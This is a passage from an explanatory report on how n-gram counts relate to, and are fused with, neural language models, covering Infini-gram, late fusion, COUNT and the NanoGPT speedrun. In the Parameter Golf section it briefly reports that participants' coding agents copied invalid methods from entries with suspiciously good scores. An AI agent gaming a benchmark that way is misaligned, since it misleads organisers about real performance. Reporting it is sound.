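| Feed-forward layer 3 | adds "-ing" | −0.58 |
| Attention head 2 | mathematical text, such as "Lemma … let s" | −0.157 |
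| Attention head 16 | "for … purposes" | −0.0019 |
| Attention head 30 | "into account" | −0.0001 |

The feed-forward results suggest that some layers do promote the endings and words in their tables. These results are hard to interpret exactly because removing a whole layer also changes all the other logits. Most effects of attention heads are too small to matter. Chen and colleagues suggest that several parts of the model may predict the same phrase, so that removing one makes little difference.

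A bigram table read from the weights can also be a poor guide to behaviour, because two models with nearly the same table can write very different text. Chen and colleagues added up the probabilities of bigrams made of toxic words in Llama-2-7B and in its chat version, which Meta had trained further on human feedback. The total barely changed, from 0.0345 to 0.0338, while the score on a standard toxicity test fell from 21.25 to 0. They conclude that the further training had hidden the model's toxic knowledge without removing it, and note that strongly worded prompts bring out toxic text from both versions at similar rates (88% and 84%).

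### Counting what follows similar strings

Counts might explain more of a model's output if they covered groups of similar histories instead of exact ones. Pather (2024), in *Beyond Self-Attention*, tested this on a transformer with about 10 million parameters that predicts Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. The model has six blocks, each made up of an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and a vocabulary of 65 characters. Pather approximated its predictions in four steps:

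1. Run a ten-character prompt through the model and save the output of each feed-forward layer.
2. For each block, find all ten-character strings in the training text for which the feed-forward layer's output points in nearly the same direction.
3. Count which characters follow those strings in the training text.
4. Add up the counts from the six blocks, with a fixed weight for each block, and turn the total into probabilities.

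For the prompt "And only l", using the first block alone gives 94 strings, all ending in "y l". Counts of the characters that follow these strings give "i" a probability of 0.39 and "o" 0.25, close to the model's 0.44 and 0.20. For "hing tremb", the model gives "l" a probability close to 1, but the first block's strings make "e" more likely. Using all six blocks raises the estimated probability of "l" to 0.997.

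Pather measured the fit on 20,000 prompts and found an average Hellinger distance of 0.17, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means distributions with no overlap. When Pather retrained the model from different random starting points, the copies differed from the original by about 0.11 on average, so the approximation is only somewhat further from the model than another copy would be. The fit benefits from thresholds and weights that Pather tuned by hand. The prompts also come from the training text, so each prompt matches itself and contributes its own true continuation.

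Pather takes the result as evidence that each block associates a prompt with a class of training strings and outputs the distribution of what follows them. But the method would probably work for any well-trained network, however it made its predictions. The fourth and fifth blocks have by far the largest weights, and strings with similar vectors that late in the network tend to get similar predictions. Since training moves a model's predictions towards the next-token distribution of its corpus, counting what follows those strings should roughly recover the predictions. The method gets its probabilities from the counts, but it relies on the network for the harder task of grouping the strings.

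### Units as edges in a graph

Chris Hay's software project *LARQL* (2026) applies the idea of stored records to individual units in much larger models. It converts a model's weights into a format that users can search and edit with database-like commands. In the video *LLMs Are Databases* (2026), Hay argues that language models are physically graph databases, not just metaphorically.

The models it handles mostly use gated feed-forward layers, in which each hidden unit has three vectors instead of a key and a value:

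output = f(x · g) × (x · u) × d

Here x is the running vector. The gate vector g largely determines whether the unit is active, u scales the result, and the unit adds the output vector d, scaled accordingly, to the running vector. LARQL puts all gate vectors into a search index and labels each unit with the tokens its output vector promotes. A query for "France" looks up the embedding of "France" and finds the units whose gate vectors match it best. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, the results include "Paris" with a score of 1436.9, "French" with 35.2 and "Europe" with 14.4. LARQL names the relations, such as "capital" and "language", by clustering units and testing them with probes.

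These edges differ from n-gram records. "Paris" rarely comes straight after "France", and the scores measure how well vectors match, not how often anything occurred. LARQL's README gives no figures on n-grams, and most of its measurements concern speed. Searching all 34 layers takes 0.3 milliseconds, and running the full model on an ordinary processor takes 517 milliseconds with the index and 535 without it. Another test shows that LARQL's version of a model predicts text almost exactly as well as the standard version, so the conversion preserves what the model computes. Any correct conversion would do that, so the test doesn't show that the model is a database.

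The evidence on editing is more relevant. In a demonstration, LARQL writes the fact that the capital of Atlantis is Poseidon into the model's weights. The edited model then completes "The capital of Atlantis is" with "Pose", the first part of "Poseidon", with a probability of 57%. It still answers "Paris" for France with a probability of 67%, though another example in the README gives 98% for the same prompt. If the settings were the same, the edit changed the model's prediction for France, contrary to the README's claim that it left the neighbouring fact intact. Even a successful edit would show only that a feed-forward layer can hold a new record, as the hand-built example does, and not that training stores the model's own knowledge in this form.

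LARQL's trace of "The capital of France is" shows why a lookup in the feed-forward layers is not enough. The last token is "is", so attention has to bring information about "France" to that position. Between layers 22 and 26, attention adds about 198 to the score for "Paris" and the feed-forward layers add about 228. The largest single contribution comes from attention in layer 24, where "Paris" rises from tenth place to first. Measuring the model's accuracy without attention would test the database claim directly. The README gives the time for a prediction without attention (33 milliseconds) but not the accuracy.

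### Units with more than one job

A common objection to all such readings is that a single unit often responds to many unrelated patterns. If a unit responds to times of day, legal phrases and fragments of code, its top output token is a misleading label, and changing its value for one pattern also changes it for the others. Researchers call it superposition when a model represents more features than it has dimensions or units.

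Some sharing of units between histories is almost unavoidable. Gemma 3 4B has about 348,000 hidden units and a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. Giving each single-token history its own unit would use three quarters of the units, leaving little room for longer histories and everything else the model has to compute. Chen and colleagues found that even whole layers have several functions. Feed-forward layer 1 in OLMo-7B promotes both "-ly" and "else". Different layers can also have the same function, as two layers in Llama-2-7B both promote "-ing".

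One reply is that units are shared less often in early layers. Voita and colleagues suggest that a model can give common words and phrases their own units there because such patterns are limited in number, whereas later layers deal with too many different concepts. Their token detectors support this, but only for a small fraction of units. They also found units that respond to a token's position in the text regardless of its content, and whose values don't seem to correspond to any meaningful set of next tokens. These units don't fit the picture of a layer as a list of records.

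The records may also exist but be spread over many units. A bigram subnetwork and a path through a whole layer can both produce a table without any unit having a single purpose. But the more freely a method can combine weights, the more easily it finds a table that the model doesn't use, as the results with random layers show.

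## What is gained by adding counts at the model's output?

An engineer can read a count table kept outside the network without searching the weights for it, and can switch it off to measure how much worse the predictions become. The simplest place to add the table is at the output, where a formula combines the network's next-token prediction with one computed from the counts. This method, called late fusion, usually lowers the loss, but the gain is smaller for larger networks and depends heavily on how closely the counted text resembles the test text.

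### Averaging probabilities or adding logits

One method is to take a weighted average of the two distributions:

P(w) = (1 − λ) P_net(w) + λ P_count(w)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the counts. The other method adds the logarithms of the count probabilities to the network's logits z before softmax:

P = softmax(z + α log P_count)

This is the same as multiplying each of the network's probabilities by P_count(w)^α and rescaling the results to sum to one. A larger α gives the counts more influence.

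The raw counts from the ferry corpus give "noon" a probability of 1 after "train leaves at". Smoothing by adding 0.1 to every token's count lowers this to 0.55 and gives every other token 0.05. Suppose a network gives "noon" a probability of 0.5, "six" 0.3, and each of the other eight tokens 0.025.

| Method | noon | six | Other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average, raw counts, λ = 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
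| Added logits, raw counts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Added logits, smoothed counts, α = 1 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Added logits, smoothed counts, α = 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The raw counts give "six" a probability of zero. Averaging lowers the model's probability for "six" only from 0.30 to 0.24. Adding logits rules it out, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If the next token is "six", the loss is then infinite, so adding logits requires smoothed counts.

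Averaging is generally safer than adding logits. It lowers the loss wherever the counts give the right token a higher probability than the network does, and it never raises the loss at any position by more than −ln(1 − λ), or 0.22 nats for λ = 0.2. It also lets the counts compensate when the network gives the right token too little probability. If the network had given "noon" only 0.001, the average would still be about 0.2, whereas adding the smoothed logits with α = 1 would give 0.011.

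Adding logits also uses the same evidence twice if the network was trained on the text that the counts came from. The network's predictions already reflect that "noon" tends to follow "at", and multiplying by the count probabilities favors "noon" again. This is why α = 1 makes "noon" so dominant in the table. Either α has to be small, or the network has to be trained with the counts already in place.

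### Learning how far to trust the counts

Maximum-entropy models, which Rosenfeld applied to language in the 1990s, also add up evidence from n-grams before a softmax, but training sets the numbers:

P(w | h) = exp(Σ_i θ_i f_i(h, w)) / Z(h)

The feature f_i is 1 if the history h followed by w ends in n-gram number i, and 0 otherwise. Each n-gram has a trained weight θ_i, and Z(h) makes the probabilities add up to one. Without regularisation, training ends when the model's expected count for each n-gram equals its count in the training text. The counts therefore still determine the weights, but the weights also account for overlap between n-grams. For example, "leaves at noon" gets only a small weight if the weight for "at noon" already accounts for most of its frequency.

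Mikolov and colleagues trained n-gram weights of this kind jointly with a recurrent network in 2011. Such a network reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. A hash function assigned each n-gram to a slot in a fixed-size list of weights, so some n-grams shared a weight.

Neubig and Dyer (2016), in *Generalizing and Hybridizing Count-based and Neural Language Models*, kept the count-based probabilities and trained the mixing weights instead. In their model, an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, computes new weights at every position. Its softmax has one entry for each vocabulary word and one for each count-based distribution. If it gives 0.2 directly to "noon" and 0.3 to a count-based distribution in which "noon" has a probability of 0.6, the final probability of "noon" is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.38.

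Training such a model poses two problems. First, counts predict the text they come from much better than they predict new text, so the network learns to rely on them too much. To avoid this, Neubig and Dyer divided the training text into ten parts and, for each part, used counts from the other nine. Second, the counts are good from the start, while the network is still random, so the model relies on the counts and the network's own predictions stay poor. To prevent this, they switched off the counts for a random half of the training examples.

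They tested the model on the Penn Treebank, a news corpus with 890,000 words of training text:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney 5-grams | 140.8 |
| LSTM | 105.9 |
| Both, counts always on in training | 108.4 |
| Both, counts off for half the examples | 95.3 |

Choosing the weights separately for each position made little difference here. When Neubig and Dyer trained the two models separately and averaged them with fixed weights, perplexity was 95.1. When they added counts from much more news text, about 1.8 billion words in all, choosing the weights at each position helped slightly, giving a perplexity of 63.5 against 65.8 for fixed weights. Most of the improvement from 95 to 64 comes from the additional text, which the LSTM was not trained on. Neubig and Dyer also found that count models tend to predict rare words better than an LSTM does, although count models are worse overall.

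### Training a network on what the counts miss

In *N-gram Is Back*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2022) added the logits of a Kneser-Ney 5-gram model to the network's own throughout training, so the network only had to learn the difference between the counts and the real distribution. In the ferry example with α = 1, the smoothed counts make "noon" 11 times as probable as "six". If the two times are in fact equally likely, the network has to raise the logit of "six" by ln 11, or 2.4, relative to "noon". Where the counts are right, it can leave all its logits equal. The loss at such positions is small from the start, so training concentrates on harder ones, such as words that depend on something much earlier in the text.

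They trained a GPT-2 model with 185 million parameters from scratch on WikiText-103, about 101 million tokens of Wikipedia articles:

| Model | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|
| 5-grams alone | 116.4 |
| GPT-2 alone | 22.2 |
| Average of the two distributions | 60.2 |
| GPT-2 trained with 5-gram logits | 21.3 |

A second type of transformer improved from 18.9 to 18.2. In both cases the gain is about 0.04 nats per word.

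The poor result for averaging is surprising and probably not a fair test of the method. With zero weight on the counts, the mixture would match the network's own perplexity of 22.2, and a weight of 0.1 can raise perplexity per token by at most 11%. A perplexity of 60.2 is possible only if the counts had a large weight or the network trained badly inside the mixture. Neubig and Dyer's fixed average did better than either of its component models alone.

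It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from training on the difference. Li and colleagues didn't compare their model with an ordinary GPT-2 that receives the 5-gram logits only after training. Magnusson and colleagues made this comparison in 2026 with a 190-million-parameter transformer and found that training with the counts was no better than adding them afterwards. Their corpus was far larger, so the result may not apply exactly to Li and colleagues' model, but it suggests that the network gains little when the counts cover the easy predictions during training.

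The design lets one swap the count model without changing the network. Li and colleagues trained a single network on a mixture of five kinds of text and gave it 5-gram counts from the matching domain. For comparison, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the ordinary GPT-2 for each domain, continuing its training on that domain's text.

| Domain | 5-grams | GPT-2 | GPT-2, fine-tuned | GPT-2 with domain 5-grams |
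|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT | 95.9 | 66.5 | 53.7 | 54.3 |
| Koran | 35.5 | 35.3 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Law | 15.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| Medical | 24.0 | 15.2 | 13.0 | 13.3 |
| Subtitles | 102.0 | 77.3 | 69.3 | 71.8 |
| Average | 54.6 | 40.9 | 34.4 | 35.3 |

Swapping the counts worked nearly as well as fine-tuning, and slightly better for law. But the network had trained on all five domains with the matching counts, so this doesn't show that it could adapt to a domain it had never seen. Choosing the count model also gives the system the text's domain, which the ordinary GPT-2 has to infer from the text itself.

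In translation, the counts were most useful early in training. Across four language pairs, they raised the average BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 33.32 to 33.79. The average rose to 33.97 when Li and colleagues reduced α to zero over the first 10,000 steps, so the best translation system did not use counts after training. On a much larger translation dataset, the gain was only 0.15 BLEU. Yang, Wang and Downey (2019), in *Using Large Corpus N-gram Statistics to Improve Recurrent Neural Language Models*, had also used n-gram statistics only to guide training.

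### Counting phrases of any length

A 5-gram model built from 101 million tokens is small by current standards. Infini-gram, Liu and colleagues' system from the first section, covers corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens. It uses a suffix array, which is a list of corpus positions sorted by the text that starts at each position.

The ferry corpus has 24 tokens, so its suffix array has 24 entries. If full stops come first in the alphabet, entries 6 to 9 are the four places where "at" occurs:

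| Entry | Position in corpus | Text from there |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22 | at noon . |
| 7 | 16 | at noon . a train … |
| 8 | 4 | at noon . the ferry … |
| 9 | 10 | at six . the train … |

"At" takes up entries 6 to 9, so its count is 9 − 6 + 1 = 4. "At noon" takes up entries 6 to 8, so its count is 3, and the ratio is again 0.75. A program finds the ends of each block by binary search, which halves the remaining range at every step, so a list with 1.4 trillion entries takes about 40 steps. The index needs seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the list, and it can stay on disk. Counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, regardless of its length.

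Infini-gram used the longest history with a match in its corpus and predicted the next token correctly at 47% of positions in human-written text, compared with 29% for 5-grams. Its accuracy exceeded 80% where that history was at least 13 tokens long and had only one continuation in the corpus.

Such figures mean little if the corpus contains the test documents, because a long match would then copy the answer. Liu and colleagues therefore excluded every document in which at least 80% of the 13-grams also occur in the test data. This removed 1.3 million documents from the Pile (0.6% of the total), including 5.3% of its files from the code-sharing site GitHub. It also removed 0.08% of the documents in RedPajama, another large public collection.

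The filter is standard, but it lets a lot of overlap through. It keeps a document if only half of it is a copy. It can also keep an edited copy, since changing one token in every 13 leaves no 13-gram intact. Infini-gram could still find matches of up to 12 tokens in such a copy.

### Smaller gains for larger networks

Liu and colleagues averaged these counts with the predictions of existing models. They used one weight for histories with a single continuation and another for the rest, and chose both weights to minimise perplexity on validation text. The table shows results for the Pile's test set, with the improvement converted into nats per token.

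| Network | Counts from | Network alone | With counts | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 117M | Pile | 22.86 | 13.58 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 1.6B | Pile | 14.61 | 9.93 | 0.39 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | Pile | 14.08 | 10.79 | 0.27 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Pile | 7.77 | 6.76 | 0.14 |
| GPT-J 6.7B | Pile | 6.51 | 5.85 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2 7B | Pile | 5.83 | 5.06 | 0.14 |
| Llama-2 70B | Pile | 4.65 | 4.20 | 0.10 |
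| Llama-2 7B | Pile and RedPajama | 5.83 | 4.66 | 0.22 |
| Llama-2 70B | Pile and RedPajama | 4.65 | 3.95 | 0.16 |

Llama-2's perplexities are not comparable with those of the other models because it splits text into different tokens. Within each family, the gain shrinks slowly as the network grows. For Llama-2, ten times as many parameters reduced the gain by a little over a quarter. Adding more counts offset this decline, and Llama-2 13B with counts from both corpora reached a perplexity of 4.42, lower than that of the 70B model alone.

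The network's training data matters at least as much as its size. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which were trained on the Pile, gained much less than GPT-2, which was trained on other text. They still gained something, which suggests that the counts contain details that a network of this size doesn't retain from its own training text. Models trained only on permissively licensed text gained the most. One of these had a perplexity of 15.71 on emails from the energy company Enron, and counts from the Pile, which includes other Enron emails, reduced it to 4.85. Liu and colleagues found that counting only the part of the Pile that matches the test domain gives nearly the whole gain.

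To rule out leftover copies, they tested Llama-2 13B on Wikipedia articles from April to August 2023, written after both corpora were complete. The gain was between 0 and 0.05 nats depending on the month, compared with 0.21 on the Pile. Some of the difference may be due to the kind of text, since the Pile also contains code, patents and court opinions, which are more repetitive than new encyclopedia articles. Still, it would be unwise to expect gains as large as those on the Pile from new text.

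Better weights recovered part of the gain. Liu and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to choose λ at each position based on the length of the match and the frequency of each matching history. The gain then ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 nats. The network's own perplexity differs between the two tests, so the texts were probably not identical and the figures are only roughly comparable.

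### Accuracy on human text is not agreement with a model

The 47% measures how often the counts predict the next token in text a person wrote. No network is involved, so it isn't the share of a language model's predictions that counts can reproduce. If a network ranked the actual next token first at 60% of positions and the counts did so at 47%, both could be right at anywhere from 7% to 47% of positions. They could also agree on a wrong token, so their total agreement could be anywhere from 7% to 87%.

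Averaging the count-based and neural predictions helps because the two overlap only partly. At positions where Llama-2 gave the actual token a very low probability, the counts still predicted it correctly more than 20% of the time, and about half the time when the matched history had a single continuation. According to Liu and colleagues, the counts work well for completing words and names, such as "College" after "Trinity", but poorly for predicting which name should come next.

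They also compared the counts with text that models had written. Under greedy decoding, every token is the one to which the model gives the highest probability, so this comparison does measure agreement with a model, though only on text it generated. Overall agreement was similar to that for human text, and slightly higher for larger models.

Adding the counts lowered perplexity, but in preliminary experiments Liu and colleagues found that it could harm open-ended generation. The counts sometimes led to completely irrelevant tokens, and the text then went off topic. The way perplexity is measured helps explain this. In a perplexity test, a bad prediction from the counts adds at most −ln(1 − λ) to the loss on a token, where λ is the weight given to the counts, and the next prediction starts again from the human text. In generation with λ = 0.1, about one token in ten is sampled from the counts.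 An absurd token stays in the text and affects everything after it, including the next lookup. Jiacheng Liu's thesis, *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (2025), presents Infini-gram as a search engine for training data.

### Tests in 2026

Magnusson and colleagues tested both kinds of late fusion on transformers with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, using up to 797 gigabytes of count scores. They took the eight most likely continuations of the longest stored history and set λ or α to 0.1. When averaging, they reduced the weight of the counts if those eight tokens covered only part of the probability. When adding logits, they reserved a total probability of at least 0.0001 for the rest of the vocabulary. That minimum is about 10^−9 per token, which becomes 0.13 when raised to the power 0.1. An unlisted token therefore becomes at most about eight times less likely relative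 to a listed token with a score near 1. Both methods helped less than feeding the same counts in at the input, but they remain useful for networks that cannot be retrained.

Late fusion also did well in very small models. In spring 2026, OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, a contest for the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes, including its code, and trains in ten minutes on eight processors. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, compared 1,430 entries and found that blending in n-gram predictions was the only technique that still clearly helped among already competitive entries. The entries with and without n-gram blending also differed in other ways, so the benefit may not be entirely due to the n-grams. The best verified score improved only from 1.064 to 1.058 bits per byte in the final week, when n-gram blending and several other techniques became common.

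The contest also showed that a faulty mixture can easily get an excellent score. A score is valid only if the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, and unadjusted count scores often don't. Idan3011 (2026) reported 0.3922 bits per byte for an n-gram mixture, but a rerun with correct normalisation gave 1.5134, worse than the 1.1478 of the network alone. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded all 48 entries below 0.9 because they suspected that test data had leaked into them. The organisers report in OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* that participants' coding agents copied invalid methods from entries with unusually good scores.

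Earlier results also show smaller gains for stronger networks. In their review of previous work, Liu and colleagues note that 5-gram counts improved recurrent networks in 2012 but that n-gram models barely improved transformers in 2020. Larger networks probably gain less because they already predict many of the same tokens correctly, using more of the context than the counts do. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that the correlation between the predictions of Pythia models and 5-gram scores falls from 0.57 at 70 million parameters to 0.44 at 2.8 billion, so the smaller gains don't mean that larger models come to resemble count tables. The largest network in any of these fusion tests is Llama-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, so the tests don't show how much counts would add to the far stronger models of 2026.

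## What is gained by feeding counts in at the model's input?

Late fusion adds the counts after the network has finished computing, so the network can't compare them with the rest of the text. Early fusion turns the counts into a vector and adds it to the network's input, where every layer can use it, combine it with information from further back, or cancel it out. Two projects from October 2026 gained a lot this way. COUNT, Magnusson and colleagues' method, reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss, and Herman Brunborg's n-gram hints shortened a well-known training race by five sixths. Both give the network statistics from far more text than it trains on, which makes the gains harder to interpret.

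### How COUNT builds the vector

At every position, COUNT does the following:

1. Find the stored histories that match the end of the text so far, and keep the J longest.
2. For each of them, read the K most frequent next tokens and their stupid-backoff scores from the table.
3. Multiply each listed token's unembedding vector by its score, and add up the results.
4. Divide by J and add the result to the current token's embedding.

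As a formula, with B[w] for the unembedding vector of token w and e for the current token's embedding:

f = (1/J) Σ_j Σ_k S(w_k | h_j) · B[w_k]

input = e + f

Magnusson and colleagues trained with K = 8 and J = 6, so f is a sum of up to 48 vectors.

A small example uses a table from the ferry corpus with histories of up to three tokens, and sets K and J to 2. Each row lists only tokens that have followed the history in the corpus. Each unembedding vector has two numbers, (2, 1) for "noon" and (2, −1) for "six".

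| Text so far | Histories used | noon | six | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the ferry leaves at | ferry leaves at; leaves at | 0.58 | 0.42 | (2, 0.17) |
| the ferry stops at | stops at; at | 0.875 | 0.125 | (2, 0.75) |

In the first row, "noon" scores 0.5 after the longer history and 0.67 after the shorter one, for an average of 0.58. "Ferry stops at" never occurs, so the second row uses shorter histories. The first number in f is 2 in both rows because both candidates are times of day and their vectors share that number. The second number measures how strongly the counts favour "noon".

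Unembedding vectors are a natural choice because the model computes its final logits by taking dot products with the same vectors. If the layers in between changed nothing, f = (2, 0.75) would add 4.75 to the logit of "noon" and 3.25 to that of "six". That makes "noon" about 4.5 times as probable as "six", whereas its averaged score is seven times as high. The direct path therefore ranks the two tokens correctly, but the layers have to correct the size of the gap. When Magnusson and colleagues used the input embeddings of the listed tokens instead, the 1B model still had a lower language-modelling loss than a standard transformer, but it did worse on downstream tasks.

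COUNT adds no trained parameters, because the table is fixed and the model already has the unembedding vectors. Those vectors change during training, so f changes too, even though the scores stay fixed.

Some of the information in the counts doesn't reach the network. A score of 0.9 is the same whether the history occurred 300 times or 3 million times, and averaging hides which history a score came from. The length of the vector f is a rough sign of confidence. It is usually long if the eight listed tokens cover most of the probability, and it is short if the history has thousands of possible continuations.

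### A large table in cheap memory

The main table holds n-gram statistics up to order six from all of Dolma 3, an open training corpus of about 6 trillion tokens. It keeps the 32 most frequent continuations of each history and takes up 797 GB, even with each score rounded to one of 256 levels. Magnusson and colleagues left out histories that occurred fewer than 265 times and 4-grams to 6-grams that occurred fewer than seven times.

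These thresholds also help keep the network from relying too much on counts of its own training text. Each history occurs at least 265 times, so one training position accounts for less than 0.4% of any row. Neubig and Dyer prevented this overreliance by holding out part of the text.

A table this size would not fit in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the training. It fits in the host computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper and mostly unused during training. The table is never updated, so the host only has to look up the rows and send them to the GPUs. It can do this for the next batch of text while the GPUs work on the current one. In the 1B model, peak memory use during training rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 gigabytes per GPU.

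The lookup takes little time, but the GPUs must also fetch and add up the unembedding vectors. With the full table, the 1B model trained at 93.1% of the standard speed. Using only the longest history instead of six raised this to 97.7%. When generating text, COUNT ran at about 96% of the standard speed.

### Converting a lower loss into compute

Magnusson and colleagues trained transformers of seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with and without COUNT. They measured each model after 10, 20 and 40 training tokens per parameter. The four larger sizes used the full table, and the three smaller ones used a 17 GB version. They averaged validation loss over 11 kinds of text, including web pages, books, code and Wikipedia.

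A difference of a few hundredths of a nat is hard to judge, so they worked out how much more compute a standard transformer would need to achieve the same loss. For each method, they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter and token, so the compute is C = 6ND. For any budget C, one can then find the split between parameters and tokens with the lowest predicted loss. Along these best splits, the formula simplifies to

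L = E + constant × C^−γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β)

The last step is to take COUNT's loss at budget C and find the larger budget at which the standard curve reaches that loss.

If α and β are both 0.3, then γ is 0.15. If the standard model's loss is also 1.2 nats above E, increasing compute by 57% multiplies this excess by 1.57^−0.15, or about 0.93, and lowers the loss by about 0.08 nats. These values are only illustrative, but they show why a modest gain in loss can correspond to a large percentage increase in compute. Each further reduction of the same size takes more compute than the one before.

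By this method, a standard transformer needs 46–89% more compute to match COUNT's validation loss, and 57% more at the 1B scale. The 57% excludes the time spent fetching the vectors. With COUNT running at 93.1% of the standard speed, the standard transformer would need closer to 46% more GPU time at 1B.

On downstream tasks, the equivalent is only 6–56%. Magnusson and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answers to 74 sets of questions about science, code, mathematics, common sense and reading. The 1B model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved by only 0.010 bits per byte. Accuracy on the 41 multiple-choice sets was higher with COUNT at almost all budgets, though accuracy is a noisy measure for models this small. Tasks probably benefit less because counts help most where the last few tokens determine what comes next, and answers to questions usually depend on something further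 back.

The percentages are somewhat uncertain, since each fit estimates five free parameters from 21 measurements. At the top of the tested range, the percentage is an extrapolation, because the standard curve reaches COUNT's loss only beyond the largest standard model trained. At the smallest sizes, some of the gain may not come from the counts. COUNT normalises the combined input and scales it up. Magnusson and colleagues left this step out of the standard models because it made the two largest ones worse, but it lowered the language-modelling loss of the smallest ones, so those would have been somewhat stronger baselines with it.

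### Changing the table after training

In early fusion, the counts pass through the same layers as everything else, so the network's own probabilities can't be separated out and compared with the final ones, as they can in late fusion. One way to see whether the network uses the count table is to change the table and leave the network unchanged.

Magnusson and colleagues gave the trained 1B models smaller general tables of 459, 142, 68 and 17 GB. The gain shrank gradually, and models with tables less than a tenth of the original size still outperformed a standard transformer. They also varied K and J after training. Small changes did little harm, but larger ones removed most of the gain even though the underlying counts were the same, evidently because the network had adapted to vectors built in a particular way.

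They also tested tables for particular subjects. The new scores were a weighted average of two tables:

S = (1 − λ) S_general + λ S_domain

In the ferry example, "leaves at" gives "noon" 0.67 and "six" 0.33. Suppose a table counted from another timetable gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Mixing the two tables with λ = 0.25 changes the scores to 0.525 and 0.475. If this is the only history used, the second number in f drops from 0.33 to 0.05. The network's parameters stay the same, but its input vector now hardly favours "noon".

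| Domain | Tokens counted | Table size | Minimum count per history | Result at λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10.7 billion | 83 GB | 4 | lower loss, higher accuracy on average |
| Biomedicine | 95.4 billion | 82 GB | 45 | slightly lower loss, mixed accuracy |
| Law | 12.3 billion | 80 GB | 8 | lower loss, higher accuracy on average |

A weight of λ = 0.25 lowered the loss in all three domains, but replacing the general table entirely (λ = 1) did not. Magnusson and colleagues chose the 0.25 weight from the same results, so the gain may be smaller in a domain where nobody has tuned the weight. The moderate gains were about as large as the original gain from the general table, 0.010 bits per byte.

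The biomedical and legal documents are part of Dolma 3, so the general table already included their counts. The special tables give these documents more weight and add rows for histories too rare to pass the general threshold of 265. The test therefore shows that the network responds to better-targeted counts, which is slightly different from showing that it can learn about a new subject. The mathematical text comes from a collection for a later stage of training. Its table has a threshold of four, so it can also include wording that the collection happens to share with the benchmarks.

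One can read and edit the rows as in any count table, and Magnusson and colleagues suggest correcting a model this way instead of retraining it. But the numbers affect predictions less directly than in late fusion. Raising the score of "six" to 0.9 changes the network's input, and the probability of "six" depends on what the layers do with that input. Owners of confidential text might also share counts where they can't share documents, although counts of long, rare phrases can still reveal fragments of the original text.

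These tests show that the models use the counts, but they can't show how much of each prediction depends on them. None of them measures how often the model's top prediction changes when f is set to zero. Even that test would be hard to interpret for a network trained with counts at every position. The sensitivity to K and J suggests that such a network might predict badly without counts only because it has never seen such inputs.

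### Against late fusion and learned tables

COUNT lowered the loss more than either kind of late fusion with the same table, plausibly because a network that receives the counts at its input can use context to judge them. After "leaves at", a formula at the output can only favour "noon" by the same amount every time. The network can compare the counts with an earlier sentence about an evening timetable and disregard them. Attention can also bring in count vectors from earlier positions, which lets the network detect whether the counts have been right so far in the document.

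COUNT also used up to six histories at each position, whereas late fusion used only the longest. Magnusson and colleagues chose this because a network can correct noisy predictions from short histories if it receives them at the input, but not if they are added after it has made its own prediction. The late-fusion models also gave the counts the same weight at every position. Weights that vary by position might have done better, as they did for Neubig and Dyer and for Liu and colleagues. Late fusion also adapted to the special domains without training, so table swapping isn't unique to early fusion.

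Magnusson and colleagues also compared COUNT with learned n-gram tables, which supply one trained vector for the last two tokens and another for the last three. For a given number of trained parameters, COUNT usually had the lowest loss. The accuracy results were similar but noisier, and sometimes a learned table or a standard transformer did best.

This comparison favours COUNT because it leaves out the size of the count table. At the 1B scale, COUNT had 797 GB of counts, while the learned table had 2.2 GB of vectors. For someone short of GPU memory, this is the right comparison, since a learned table needs constant updates during training and is hard to keep outside GPU memory. It is little help in judging whether counts or trained vectors make better use of a given number of bytes. COUNT also had access to longer n-grams than the learned tables, and with a 190M model, orders up to six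 gave a lower loss than orders up to three.

### N-gram hints in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The project's repository, *Modded-NanoGPT*, sets the target at a cross-entropy loss of 3.28 on validation text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model took 45 minutes to reach that loss in 2024. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, participants had cut the time to about 3 minutes by January 2025, mostly through better optimisers, attention patterns and number formats.

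N-grams had already contributed to some of the later records. A hashed table of learned bigram vectors cut the time from 104.9 to 99.3 seconds, and the 39.9-second record included a hashed n-gram table with 84.6 million rows, along with many other changes. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) then used hints to cut the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds, a reduction of 83.2%. All the earlier records since January 2025 had together cut the time by 81.4%.

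Brunborg builds a lookup table, called a hint corpus, of the tokens that follow each n-gram in 37 billion tokens of training data. He builds it on the computer's CPUs, which had been mostly idle during a run. At each position, the model receives the most common next tokens from the table as hints.

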